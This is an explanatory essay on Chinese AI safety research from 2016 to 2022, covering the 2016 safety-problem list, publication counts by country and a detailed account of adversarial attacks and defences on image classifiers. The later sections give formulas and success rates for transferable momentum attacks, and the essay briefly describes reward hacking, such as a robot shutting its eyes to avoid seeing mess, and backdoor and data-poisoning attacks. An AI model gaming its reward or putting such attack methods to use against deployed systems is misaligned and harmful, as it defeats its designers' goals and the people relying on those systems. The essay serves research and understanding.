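# How Chinese academic machine learning research took up AI safety problems, 2016 to 2022

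## The 2016 list of safety problems and the Chinese research system

AI safety is technical research that aims to find and prevent unintended behaviour in artificial intelligence systems. It became a named field mainly in the United States and Britain, where in the mid-2010s a small number of researchers began to turn older worries about very capable machines into problems that a machine learning laboratory could work on. Chinese universities and laboratories were already publishing very large numbers of machine learning papers. Between 2016 and 2022, a growing body of their work touched on the same problems. Chinese groups took up some of these problems immediately, reshaped others and did little work on a few.

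*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems that its authors thought researchers could start on straight away, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that list. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Toner and Acharya (2022), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), later mapped the literature in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* and found a group of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. *Concrete Problems* was the group's second most cited work, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*.

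### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The list deals with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Most of its examples assume reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a program, the agent, acts in some environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the results. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer writes the rule that produces the number, and a good deal can go wrong between that rule and what the designer had in mind. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems with an imaginary office robot:

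- Side effects: a robot that earns reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward takes no account of vases.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check everything the robot throws away, so it has to learn from a few checks that a stray phone is not like a stray sweet wrapper.
- Safe exploration: a robot that is trying out ways to mop pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket.
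- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its job on factory floors uses the same harsh cleaning materials in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer can recognise good behaviour but evaluating it often enough would take too much time or money. Safe exploration and distributional shift can be problems even when the objective is correct, because harm can come from the learning process or from training data that differ from the conditions in which the system is used.

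Amodei and colleagues wanted to separate AI safety from arguments about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. They thought a useful discussion of accidents didn't need such scenarios, which tended to make it speculative and vague. So for each problem they proposed experiments that a university group of the time could have run. For side effects, they proposed a simulated room full of obstacles, with a new layout in every round, to test whether an agent learns to leave the obstacles alone without being told to. For oversight, they proposed showing an agent its reward in a random tenth of rounds and comparing its learning speed with that of an agent that always sees its reward. For distributional shift, they proposed a speech recogniser that still estimates its own uncertainty accurately when speakers have unfamiliar accents.

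Some of the five problems had already been studied more than others. Safe exploration had a sizeable literature, and Amodei and colleagues call it arguably the most studied of the five. Research on distributional shift could draw on decades of statistics. In this problem, a model learns from data with distribution *p*₀ and is then applied to data with distribution *p*\*. It should both perform well on *p*\* and detect when it is performing badly.

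There was no equally neat way to handle side effects. A designer could subtract from the reward a penalty *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state, but the agent would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. The penalty could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is a poor safety baseline for a robot that is holding something heavy. The results also depend on how the designer describes the state, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

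This unevenness matters when judging later uptake, in China or elsewhere, because a research group can enter a subject that already has algorithms and tests much more easily than one where nobody has agreed on what to measure. If researchers in a country do little work on side effects, the reason may therefore have little to do with that country.

The five problems do not include deliberate attack. The paper puts security in a closing list of related problems, alongside privacy, fairness and misuse, and mentions maliciously altered inputs mainly as one way a learned reward could go wrong. The distinction between accident and attack is less natural in Chinese, where one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security.

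### Specification, robustness and assurance

Researchers at DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, soon regrouped the list into robustness and specification problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small test worlds in which the agent sees a reward while a second score, hidden from it, records whether it behaves as its designers intended. If the reward and the hidden score are the same function, any failure is a robustness problem, because the agent has the right goal but fails to achieve it. If the two differ, it is a specification problem, because the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

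A DeepMind article of September 2018 added a third category, assurance. The *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, adopted the three categories.

| Category | Meaning | Problems from the 2016 list | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining the purpose of the system | Reward hacking, side effects | Fairness |
| Robustness | Designing the system to withstand disturbances | Safe exploration, distributional shift | Verification, worst-case performance |
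| Assurance | Monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during use | None | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

The workshop's scheme has no separate entry for scalable oversight. The addition of attackers is a more important change for the Chinese case. DeepMind's 2017 test worlds already included adversaries under robustness, and Toner and Acharya report that the laboratory's later description of robustness did too. A group studying attacks on image classifiers was therefore working outside the five problems in 2016, but the same work clearly counted as AI safety two years later.

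Such work typically studies adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often invisibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In an early demonstration from 2014, changes to pixels too small for people to notice led a classifier to label a school bus and a white dog as ostriches. Later researchers caused similar errors with physical objects, for example by putting a few stickers on a stop sign, which a model then classified as a speed limit sign. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the model during training, and the model then works normally until a chosen trigger appears. Distributional shift can cause errors without an attacker. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* gives the example of a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a fish, which it cannot label correctly because its training included no fish.

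Reward learning and value alignment also belong on the specification side. Reward learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback instead of writing the reward by hand. In its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and infers which reward would explain them. Value alignment is the broader aim of making a system's goals match those of the people it serves. According to a summary of a later research agenda on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, this is difficult because values are hard to specify. A paper on reward learning is weak evidence of an interest in alignment, since an engineer may use the method simply because demonstrating a movement to a robot arm is quicker than programming it.

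### Universities, academies and companies

Tsinghua University and Peking University, both in Beijing, are the two leading Chinese universities in AI. Zhang Bo helped found Tsinghua's AI group in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois in connection with that work, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI. In 2018, Tsinghua chose Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, to lead its new Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university also appointed Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, to an advisory committee for computer science, as VentureBeat's *Tsinghua University plans to open AI research center in China* reported. Peking University set up an institute of the same name in 2019.

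The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state organisation that runs research institutes across the sciences. Two of them, the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology, are prominent in AI. A Tsinghua report, summarised in China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding*, credits the Academy with 26,176 AI papers between 1997 and 2017, more than any other institution. The total is high partly because it combines the output of many institutes, as does that of the runner-up, the French National Center for Scientific Research.

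Newer state-backed laboratories sit between the universities, the government and industry. The best known in this period was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which opened on 14 November 2018. Deng (2018), in *Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, names the city of Beijing and its Haidian district as supporters. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, adds the science ministry as a founder and lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii and Xiaomi as backers.

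BAAI had a research centre for AI ethics and safety from early on, led by Zeng Yi. But BAAI worked mainly through a scheme to support 300 leading scientists over three years, who could choose any project not on an unpublished list of exclusions. Of the first 65 scientists, only four worked in the private sector; the rest held posts at universities and research institutes. The Beijing Municipal Government says that BAAI "assisted" more than 1,470 papers in its first three years, and many of these presumably also list a university affiliation. Logogram judges that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, although its first head, Huang Tiejun, has spoken about the dangers of advanced AI for years.

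The state also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 after a career at the University of California, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory and a group at Peking University now publish safety research on the most advanced models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*.

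Companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and SenseTime also do their own research. Between 2019 and 2022, three more Chinese universities and Huawei entered the top group of institutions for AI research, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). Academic and commercial research overlap. BAAI and the image-recognition company Megvii had a joint laboratory, and Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells tools for securing AI systems, so he has a commercial as well as a scientific reason to stress the weaknesses of current models.

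Microsoft Research Asia is harder to classify. Microsoft (1998) announced the Beijing laboratory in November 1998 and planned to invest $80 million in it over six years. By its twentieth anniversary, the laboratory had published more than 5,000 papers and had about 7,000 alumni, according to Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*. Wang (2016), in the Chinese magazine *People*, counted over 500 former members at large Chinese technology companies, including Baidu's president. The Microsoft article also repeats a saying, from one of the laboratory's own senior scientists, that more than half of China's technology leaders came from there. That is not a count, but even by the lower figures, an American company was one of the main training grounds for Chinese AI.

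### What makes a paper Chinese

"Chinese research" here means research by authors whose stated institution is in China, whatever their nationality. Papers list affiliations but not nationalities, so this is the only definition that anyone can apply to thousands of them, though it is imprecise.

Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, is hard to classify by country. A ranking of AI work by BenchCouncil, a benchmarking organisation, lists the laboratory under China. It also includes an image-recognition paper written jointly by researchers at Tsinghua, Xi'an Jiaotong University and Microsoft Research Asia. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), a study from the Paulson Institute, sorts researchers by where they live in one chart and by where their employer has its headquarters in another. A Microsoft scientist in Beijing is therefore counted in China in the first chart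 and at an American institution in the second.

Students abroad make a larger difference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) recounts a study by the Paulson Institute's MacroPolo of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious machine learning conference. Of these researchers, 29% had taken their first degree in China, but only 11% worked at Chinese institutions. Among those with Chinese first degrees, 56% lived in the United States and 34% in China. A Tsinghua graduate who writes about adversarial examples as a doctoral student in California therefore adds to the American total, but if she then takes a post in Shanghai, her next paper on the subject adds to the Chinese one.

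Few of those already in America made that move. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the sample who had studied in China and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. The ten may matter more than such a small group usually would, because five became professors at leading Chinese universities and can steer the work of many students.

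The bigger change was that more people stayed in China to begin with. By NeurIPS 2022, the share of authors with Chinese first degrees had risen to 47% and the share at Chinese institutions to 28%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The conference had grown from 1,428 papers to 2,671 and become slightly less selective, so the two samples are not fully comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Chinese-affiliated papers on almost any machine learning topic should therefore have multiplied over these years. We can infer little from a rising number of Chinese papers on safe exploration, for example, without comparing it with the growth in other topics.

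Chinese authors at conferences like NeurIPS do not represent Chinese research as a whole. China published more AI papers than any other country between 2013 and 2017, yet Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* (2019) quotes Sun Zhenan, of the Institute of Automation, on the need for more effort to join international academic circles. Researchers who had trained at Microsoft Research Asia or in California probably came across the 2016 list early, while those at provincial universities may have learned of it late, or in pieces, through papers on particular techniques.

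A shared keyword is therefore not enough to show that an idea spread. For each problem, the evidence from 2016 to 2022 has to distinguish between three outcomes. If Chinese researchers adopted the problem, their papers should pose it in much the same form as the 2016 list or its successors and test solutions on comparable tasks. If they recast it, their methods may look familiar but serve a different purpose, such as stopping attackers instead of preventing accidents. If they did not take it up, there should be little Chinese work on it, even where researchers elsewhere had found a way to make progress.

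## What publication counts show

Publication counts show how much Chinese researchers published on a safety topic, when they began, and how their output compared with other countries'. They reveal little about motive, so they rarely show whether researchers adopted a problem or redefined it. They are most useful for finding topics where Chinese output was unusually high or low.

### Eight clusters on a map of science

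Toner and Acharya counted papers by topic using CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers that cite one another into research clusters. Its collection includes Western databases such as Web of Science, as well as China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals.

They used three overviews of safety research to draw up keywords for robustness, interpretability (research on how a model arrives at its outputs) and reward learning. They then found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each, they kept 13 clusters. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

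Clustering papers by their citations takes more work than a keyword search, but it also finds papers that use other vocabulary. A paper on fooling face recognition may not contain the phrase "adversarial example", yet it will probably cite the same earlier work and so be in the same cluster.

| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
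| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
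| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People who train robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The estimates have a margin of error of plus or minus ten percentage points, and Toner and Acharya give inconsistent figures for two of the reward learning clusters. If the lower figures are right, about 2,550 of the 4,039 reward learning papers are relevant to safety. About 5,600 of the 6,154 robustness papers are relevant.

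The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Output rose slowly from about 2015 and began to rise much faster around 2017. Between 2018 and 2020 it grew rapidly in both China and the United States, although American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. Since adversarial examples dominate these clusters, most of the Chinese growth was probably in research on attacks and defences, which is weak evidence of interest in accidents.

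China lagged much further behind in interpretability, where the United States led and the European Union came a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have contributed to the EU's output, because the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. They don't explain the low Chinese output, and say only that Chinese researchers had not taken up interpretability as eagerly as robustness, at least in these clusters.

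Chinese output on reward learning grew significantly between 2015 and 2019, which put China third behind the United States and the European Union. These clusters of papers belong mainly to robotics, so the growth is weak evidence of an early interest in alignment. Their most cited work is a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, followed by two papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 2004 and 2000. Toner and Acharya were unsure whether to include learning from demonstrations, and thought much of the research had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The growth also began a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, so that paper can't have started it.

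The keywords limit what this method can find. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term throughout machine learning, and they had no keyword for side effects. They did include "safe exploration", but none of the eight clusters is mainly about it. They warn that some reward learning papers may be in a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning, which they would not have counted as safety research, and the same could easily be true of safe exploration papers. The map therefore doesn't show that Chinese researchers neglected these problems.

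An earlier count provides a rough worldwide baseline. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three publication databases for papers up to 2019, using a separate query for each of eleven subjects. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. Far fewer papers covered reward hacking or interruptibility, meaning whether people can safely stop a system.

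Juric and colleagues did not break down their results by country, and they acknowledge that their queries may have counted too many or too few papers. Still, their results make the Chinese lag in interpretability more striking, because interpretability research was growing the most. Low Chinese output on reward hacking would be much less surprising, because few researchers anywhere were publishing on it under that name.

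### National shares from 2017 to 2023

In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research and technology, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 12% had Chinese authors and 40% had American authors. A later edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covers 2018 to 2023.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
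|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | about 2% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| With American authors | 40% | 30% |
| With European authors | 19% | 18% |
| Most cited tenth: Chinese authors | 20% | 18% |
| Most cited tenth: American authors | 58% | 44% |
| Most cited tenth: European authors | 15% | 17% |

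An article with authors in two countries counts towards both. In both editions, China came second among individual countries, and its share of safety research was lower than its share of all AI research. This comparison is more informative than the growth rate because it accounts for the general rise in Chinese machine learning output. The lower share means that Chinese researchers as a group put less of their effort into safety than researchers elsewhere did, at least in the articles that ETO covered.

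China contributed fewer articles than the United States, but they were no less influential, judged by the share that were among the most cited. ETO defines the most cited articles as the top tenth of each publication year. Its percentages imply that about 17% of articles with Chinese authors reached this group in 2017–2022, compared with 14.5% of those with American authors. In the later edition, the two rates are almost equal at about 15%. Part of the reason may be that ETO leaves out articles that appeared only in Chinese, which would probably have drawn fewer citations from researchers abroad.

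A change in the data is a much more likely explanation for the smaller American lead in the later edition than a real decline. The two editions share five of their six years, so if the method had stayed the same, they would differ only in that 2023 replaced 2017. The percentages imply about 12,000 articles with American authors in the earlier edition and 13,500 in the later one. The total rose by 15,000, so American authors would account for only a tenth of the net increase, even though American researchers did not withdraw from AI safety in 2023.

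ETO puts the American decline relative to Europe at "a couple percentage points", far less than the difference between its two published sets of figures, so presumably it had also revised its estimates for the earlier years. It calls the numbers "fuzzy estimates" and warns that the difference may mean nothing. The steady 12% for China deserves the same caution, because a revision could have hidden a real rise or fall.

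### How far the Chinese share could be wrong

ETO's definition of safety is very broad. It trained a machine learning model to pick out articles on safety, security and related concerns, and acknowledges that the model sometimes selects irrelevant ones. The prominent clusters it lists cover poisoned training data, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. Of these, only out-of-distribution detection comes close to one of the five problems from 2016.

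A single percentage for such a mixture can hide large differences between topics. For example, the overall Chinese share could be 12% even if Chinese researchers wrote a quarter of the papers on adversarial examples and almost none on gender bias. Toner and Acharya's clusters suggest that the share varied considerably by topic, so the ETO figure is a poor guide to the Chinese share of research on any one problem.

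How broadly AI safety is defined also affects the measured size of the field. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters contain less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mostly of AI research, while ETO puts AI safety at about 2% of AI research. What counts as AI safety is a matter of judgement, so neither percentage is the correct one, and the two counts also cover different years.

ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so it can include Chinese-language articles that have an English abstract but omits those published solely in Chinese. This must lower the Chinese share. In the 2017–2022 edition, the percentages imply about 3,600 articles with Chinese authors, some 8,400 fewer than for the United States. For the omission to change the ranking, Chinese researchers would need to have published more than twice as many safety articles solely in Chinese as they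 did with an English title or abstract.

Some records also lack the authors' country. If one article in five lacked it, spread evenly across countries, the Chinese share of the articles with a known country would be 15% instead of 12%, and the American share 50% instead of 40%, so the ratio between them would not change. The comparison would be misleading only if the information were missing more often for one country than for the other. ETO does not publish the rate of missing data for each country, so this remains a possible source of error.

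Toner and Acharya checked for the language problem by translating their keywords into Chinese and rerunning some of the searches. They found no further clusters with a high proportion of these terms. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published on these subjects in English or cited enough English-language work for their papers to fall into the same clusters. The search should have had a good chance of finding a separate Chinese literature on AI safety, with its own core texts and few references to foreign work, if one had existed.

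They describe the check as informal, and it could have missed relevant articles. A translated keyword finds an article only if the Chinese text uses that translation, and a researcher worried about accidents might have used the broader word *anquan* (safety or security) instead. The search looked for clusters with many matches, so it would also have missed articles scattered thinly across other clusters.

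The result is also less reassuring for ETO's percentages than for the map. Chinese-language articles that cite English work belong to the same clusters as that work, so Toner and Acharya could count them. ETO would still leave out any that had no English title or abstract. The check therefore makes a large hidden literature with its own problems unlikely, but it doesn't show how many ordinary Chinese-language papers ETO missed.

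### Research on frontier models after 2022

Later counts by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, give an idea of how little Chinese research dealt with the safety of the most advanced models before 2023. As Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains, its database begins in April 2023 and includes only papers that concern frontier models and have substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Concordia AI uses "frontier models" mainly for leading general-purpose systems, but also for AI models for scientific research.

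Concordia AI found an average of six such papers a month from April to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six months. Its *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, puts the averages at about seven a month for 2023 and 18 a month for 2024. Because output had been steady during 2024, Concordia AI thought interest might have levelled off after the sharp rise that followed the release of ChatGPT.

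Concordia AI's July 2026 report counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These single-month totals are not strictly comparable with the monthly averages for 2023 and 2024, because papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines. But the increase from about seven to 57 is far too large to be explained by conference timing.

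The number of research groups rose as well. Concordia AI lists a group as important if one of its researchers is among the last two or three names on at least three papers, since the people named there usually guided the work. It found 11 such groups in May 2024 and 24 that December. EconoTimes gives 28 for the 2026 report, 20 of them at universities, and adds that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten. Some of the increase during 2024 may be due to researchers having more time to reach three papers. The increase from seven of these papers a month to 18 does not depend on that threshold.

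Alignment was the most common subject in the database in May 2024, while interpretability made up a much smaller share. This resembles the lag that Toner and Acharya had found several years earlier, but *The State of AI Safety in China* attributes it partly to the database's exclusion of smaller models, which much interpretability research uses. Interpretability grew during 2024, both in the number of papers and as a share of the total.

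The same exclusion makes it hard to extend the series back to 2016. Concordia AI places GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, below the frontier, but counts GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, as a frontier model. Almost no general-purpose system from 2016 to 2022 would therefore qualify, and a 2019 Chinese paper about attacks on image classifiers would not count. By this definition, the Chinese total before 2023 must be close to zero, and most research from elsewhere would be excluded too.

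Counts of safety papers depend heavily on how safety is defined. ETO's later edition implies about 5,400 safety articles with Chinese authors between 2018 and 2023, an average of 900 a year, while Concordia AI's figure for 2023, seven papers a month, would come to only 84 a year. Chinese researchers thus had plenty of experience with attacks, robustness and related subjects when ChatGPT appeared, but few were yet publishing on the safety of the newest language models.

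## Experiments on adversarial examples and backdoors

Chinese groups were strongest in research on fooling image classifiers and defending them. Most papers in the robustness clusters where Toner and Acharya found rapid Chinese growth from 2018 cover these subjects. Researchers in this area use the same few datasets and simple measures of success, so their results are easier to compare than those in most other parts of AI safety.

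### One-step and iterative attacks

An image classifier receives a list of pixel values, *x*, and gives each possible label a score. Its loss, *J*(*x*, *y*), measures how badly it does when the true label is *y*. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. During training, engineers adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

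The attacker calculates the gradient, ∇*J*(*x*, *y*), which gives how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker changes no pixel by more than a set limit, ε, so that the alteration is hard to see. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and most of the experiments described here use an ε of 16 or less.

The fast gradient sign method, from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, spends the whole budget in one step:

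*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x*′ is the altered image, and "sign" replaces each positive entry in the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Every pixel therefore moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method is quick, but it assumes that the gradient stays the same from *x* to *x*′, which is often false for a large change.

An iterative attack takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

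*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*))

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps. If the attacker takes *T* steps and sets α = ε/*T*, no pixel can change by more than ε. Such an attack almost always fools the model whose gradients it uses.

In practice, attackers often can't see inside the target model. Researchers call an attack under these conditions a black-box attack, and one in which the attacker knows the whole model a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can alter images to fool a model of their own, and these images often fool the target too, because different models learn similar boundaries between labels. Images made by iterative attacks are less likely to fool the target than those made by one-step attacks, because over many steps the attack increasingly exploits details that only the attacker's own model has.

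### The momentum attack

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, borrowed a solution from the training of neural networks. Six of the seven authors worked at Tsinghua and one at Intel Labs China. In training, momentum means that each update follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one, which helps the process get past small bumps and dips. The Tsinghua group did the same with pixels:

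*g*ₜ₊₁ = μ · *g*ₜ + ∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*) / ‖∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*)‖₁

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + α · sign(*g*ₜ₊₁)

The running total, *g*, starts at zero. The decay factor, μ, sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the method is the plain iterative attack, and with μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. ‖∇*J*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The group divided each gradient by this sum to give them all the same total size, because it had noticed that raw gradients differ a lot in size from one step to the next.

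A made-up image with two pixels shows the effect. Both pixels start at 100, the budget is ε = 4, and μ = 1. The attacker takes two steps, so α = 2.

| | Gradient | Gradient after division | Running total *g* | Image, momentum attack | Image, plain iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0, 0) | (100, 100) | (100, 100) |
| Step 1 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (102, 102) | (102, 102) |
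| Step 2 | (9, −1) | (0.9, −0.1) | (1.65, 0.15) | (104, 104) | (104, 100) |

After one step the two images are identical. At the second step, the gradient for the second pixel is slightly negative, so the plain attack moves that pixel back to 100. The momentum attack adds the new −0.1 to the 0.25 kept from the first step, which leaves 0.15, so the pixel rises to 104. Without the division, the gradients of 1 and −1 would have cancelled.

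On the attacker's own model, the plain attack makes the better second step. Judging by the gradient, it adds 2 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 20 to the loss, while the momentum attack adds 2 × 9 − 2 × 1 = 16. But suppose the small reversal is peculiar to this model, and a second model's loss rises by 1 for every unit of brightness added to either pixel. Over both steps, the plain attack then raises the second model's loss by 4 and the momentum attack raises it by 8. If the second model makes a mistake once its loss has risen by 6, only the momentum image fools it. If both models shared the reversal, the momentum attack would do slightly worse than the plain one.

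Dong and colleagues found some evidence for this account. Over 1,000 images, successive changes pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They also suggested that part of the improvement may come from making a larger total change within the same limit on each pixel. Steadier steps add up to a larger change, which in the example is (4, 4) instead of (4, 0).

The group tested the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They chose 1,000 photographs that all seven of their test models classified correctly, and used ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. Three of the models had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which adds altered images made with several different models to the training data. The table shows how often images made with Inception v3 fooled that model and five of the others.

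| Target model | One step | Iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum to the iterative attack roughly doubled its success rate against models the attacker had not seen, without reducing its success against the known model. With more steps, the plain attack succeeded less often against unseen models, while the momentum attack's success rate stayed high. When the group varied the decay factor μ from 0 to 2, success against unseen models peaked at around μ = 1.

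Adversarially trained models still resisted most of these images, so the group also attacked several models together. They averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and calculated the gradient from the average. Images made this way with three ordinary models fooled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time. With six models, the attack fooled the held-out adversarially trained model 23% to 40% of the time, about twice as often as the plain iterative attack. The group says that an image made with more models is more likely to fool a new one, just as a classifier trained on more data is more likely to recognise a new photograph.

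### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017, Google Brain organised a contest at NIPS (now NeurIPS) that tested every adversarial attack against every defence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, explain that researchers had been testing their own methods, so it was hard to tell whether a defence was strong or had just never been tested against a good attack.

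The competition had three tracks: non-targeted attacks, which had to cause any wrong label; targeted attacks, which had to cause a particular wrong label; and defences. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret images. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers set the perturbation limit at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16. Attackers could not query the defences, so their attacks had to transfer from other models. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

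The Tsinghua team, TSAIL, won all three tracks. In the non-targeted track, its momentum attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time, against 77.7% for the runner-up and 34.6% for the organisers' one-step baseline. Its lead was larger in the targeted track, 40.2% to 36.9%. In the team's own tests, targeted attacks had not transferred between models, so it aimed its entry at several widely used models, presumably hoping that many defences were built on them.

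In the defence track, TSAIL's entry correctly classified 691,044 of 725,000 altered images, or 95.3%. The runner-up scored 92.4% and took more than twice as long per batch.

The official ranking used average scores, but the organisers later calculated worst-case scores, meaning each entry's result against its most difficult opponent. The worst case matters more for security, since a real attacker can choose the best available method. TSAIL's defence had a worst-case score of 11.8%, so at least one attack beat it almost nine times in ten. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, had ranked 24th. TSAIL's non-targeted attack scored 13.6% against the defence that resisted it best, while the runner-up's worst-case score was 34.1%.

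### The winning defence and the attack that broke it

TSAIL defended its classifiers by cleaning images before classifying them. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a network to make each altered image match the original, pixel by pixel. The network removed much of the noise, but the classifier still made mistakes because the remaining noise grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, the disturbance was almost as large as it was without cleaning.

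The group therefore changed the aim of the cleaning. If *x* is the original image, *x̂* the cleaned one and *f*ₗ(*x*) the classifier's response to *x* at layer *l*, the new training loss was

*L* = ‖*f*ₗ(*x̂*) − *f*ₗ(*x*)‖

for a layer near the top. The denoiser no longer had to restore the pixels, as long as the classifier reacted to the cleaned image as it would have reacted to the original. In fact, the cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the altered ones. The denoiser was adding helpful changes of its own.

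Training used only 30,000 original photographs, from which the group made 210,000 altered ones. In the following table of classification accuracy, "known classifier" means the attacker used the defended classifier's gradients, and "unknown classifier" means the attack had to transfer from another classifier.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Known classifier, ε = 4 | Known classifier, ε = 16 | Unknown classifier, ε = 4 | Unknown classifier, ε = 16 |
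|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-by-pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The guided denoiser also worked on classes of object that were not in its training data, and a denoiser trained with one classifier protected a second classifier nearly as well as a denoiser trained with that second classifier.

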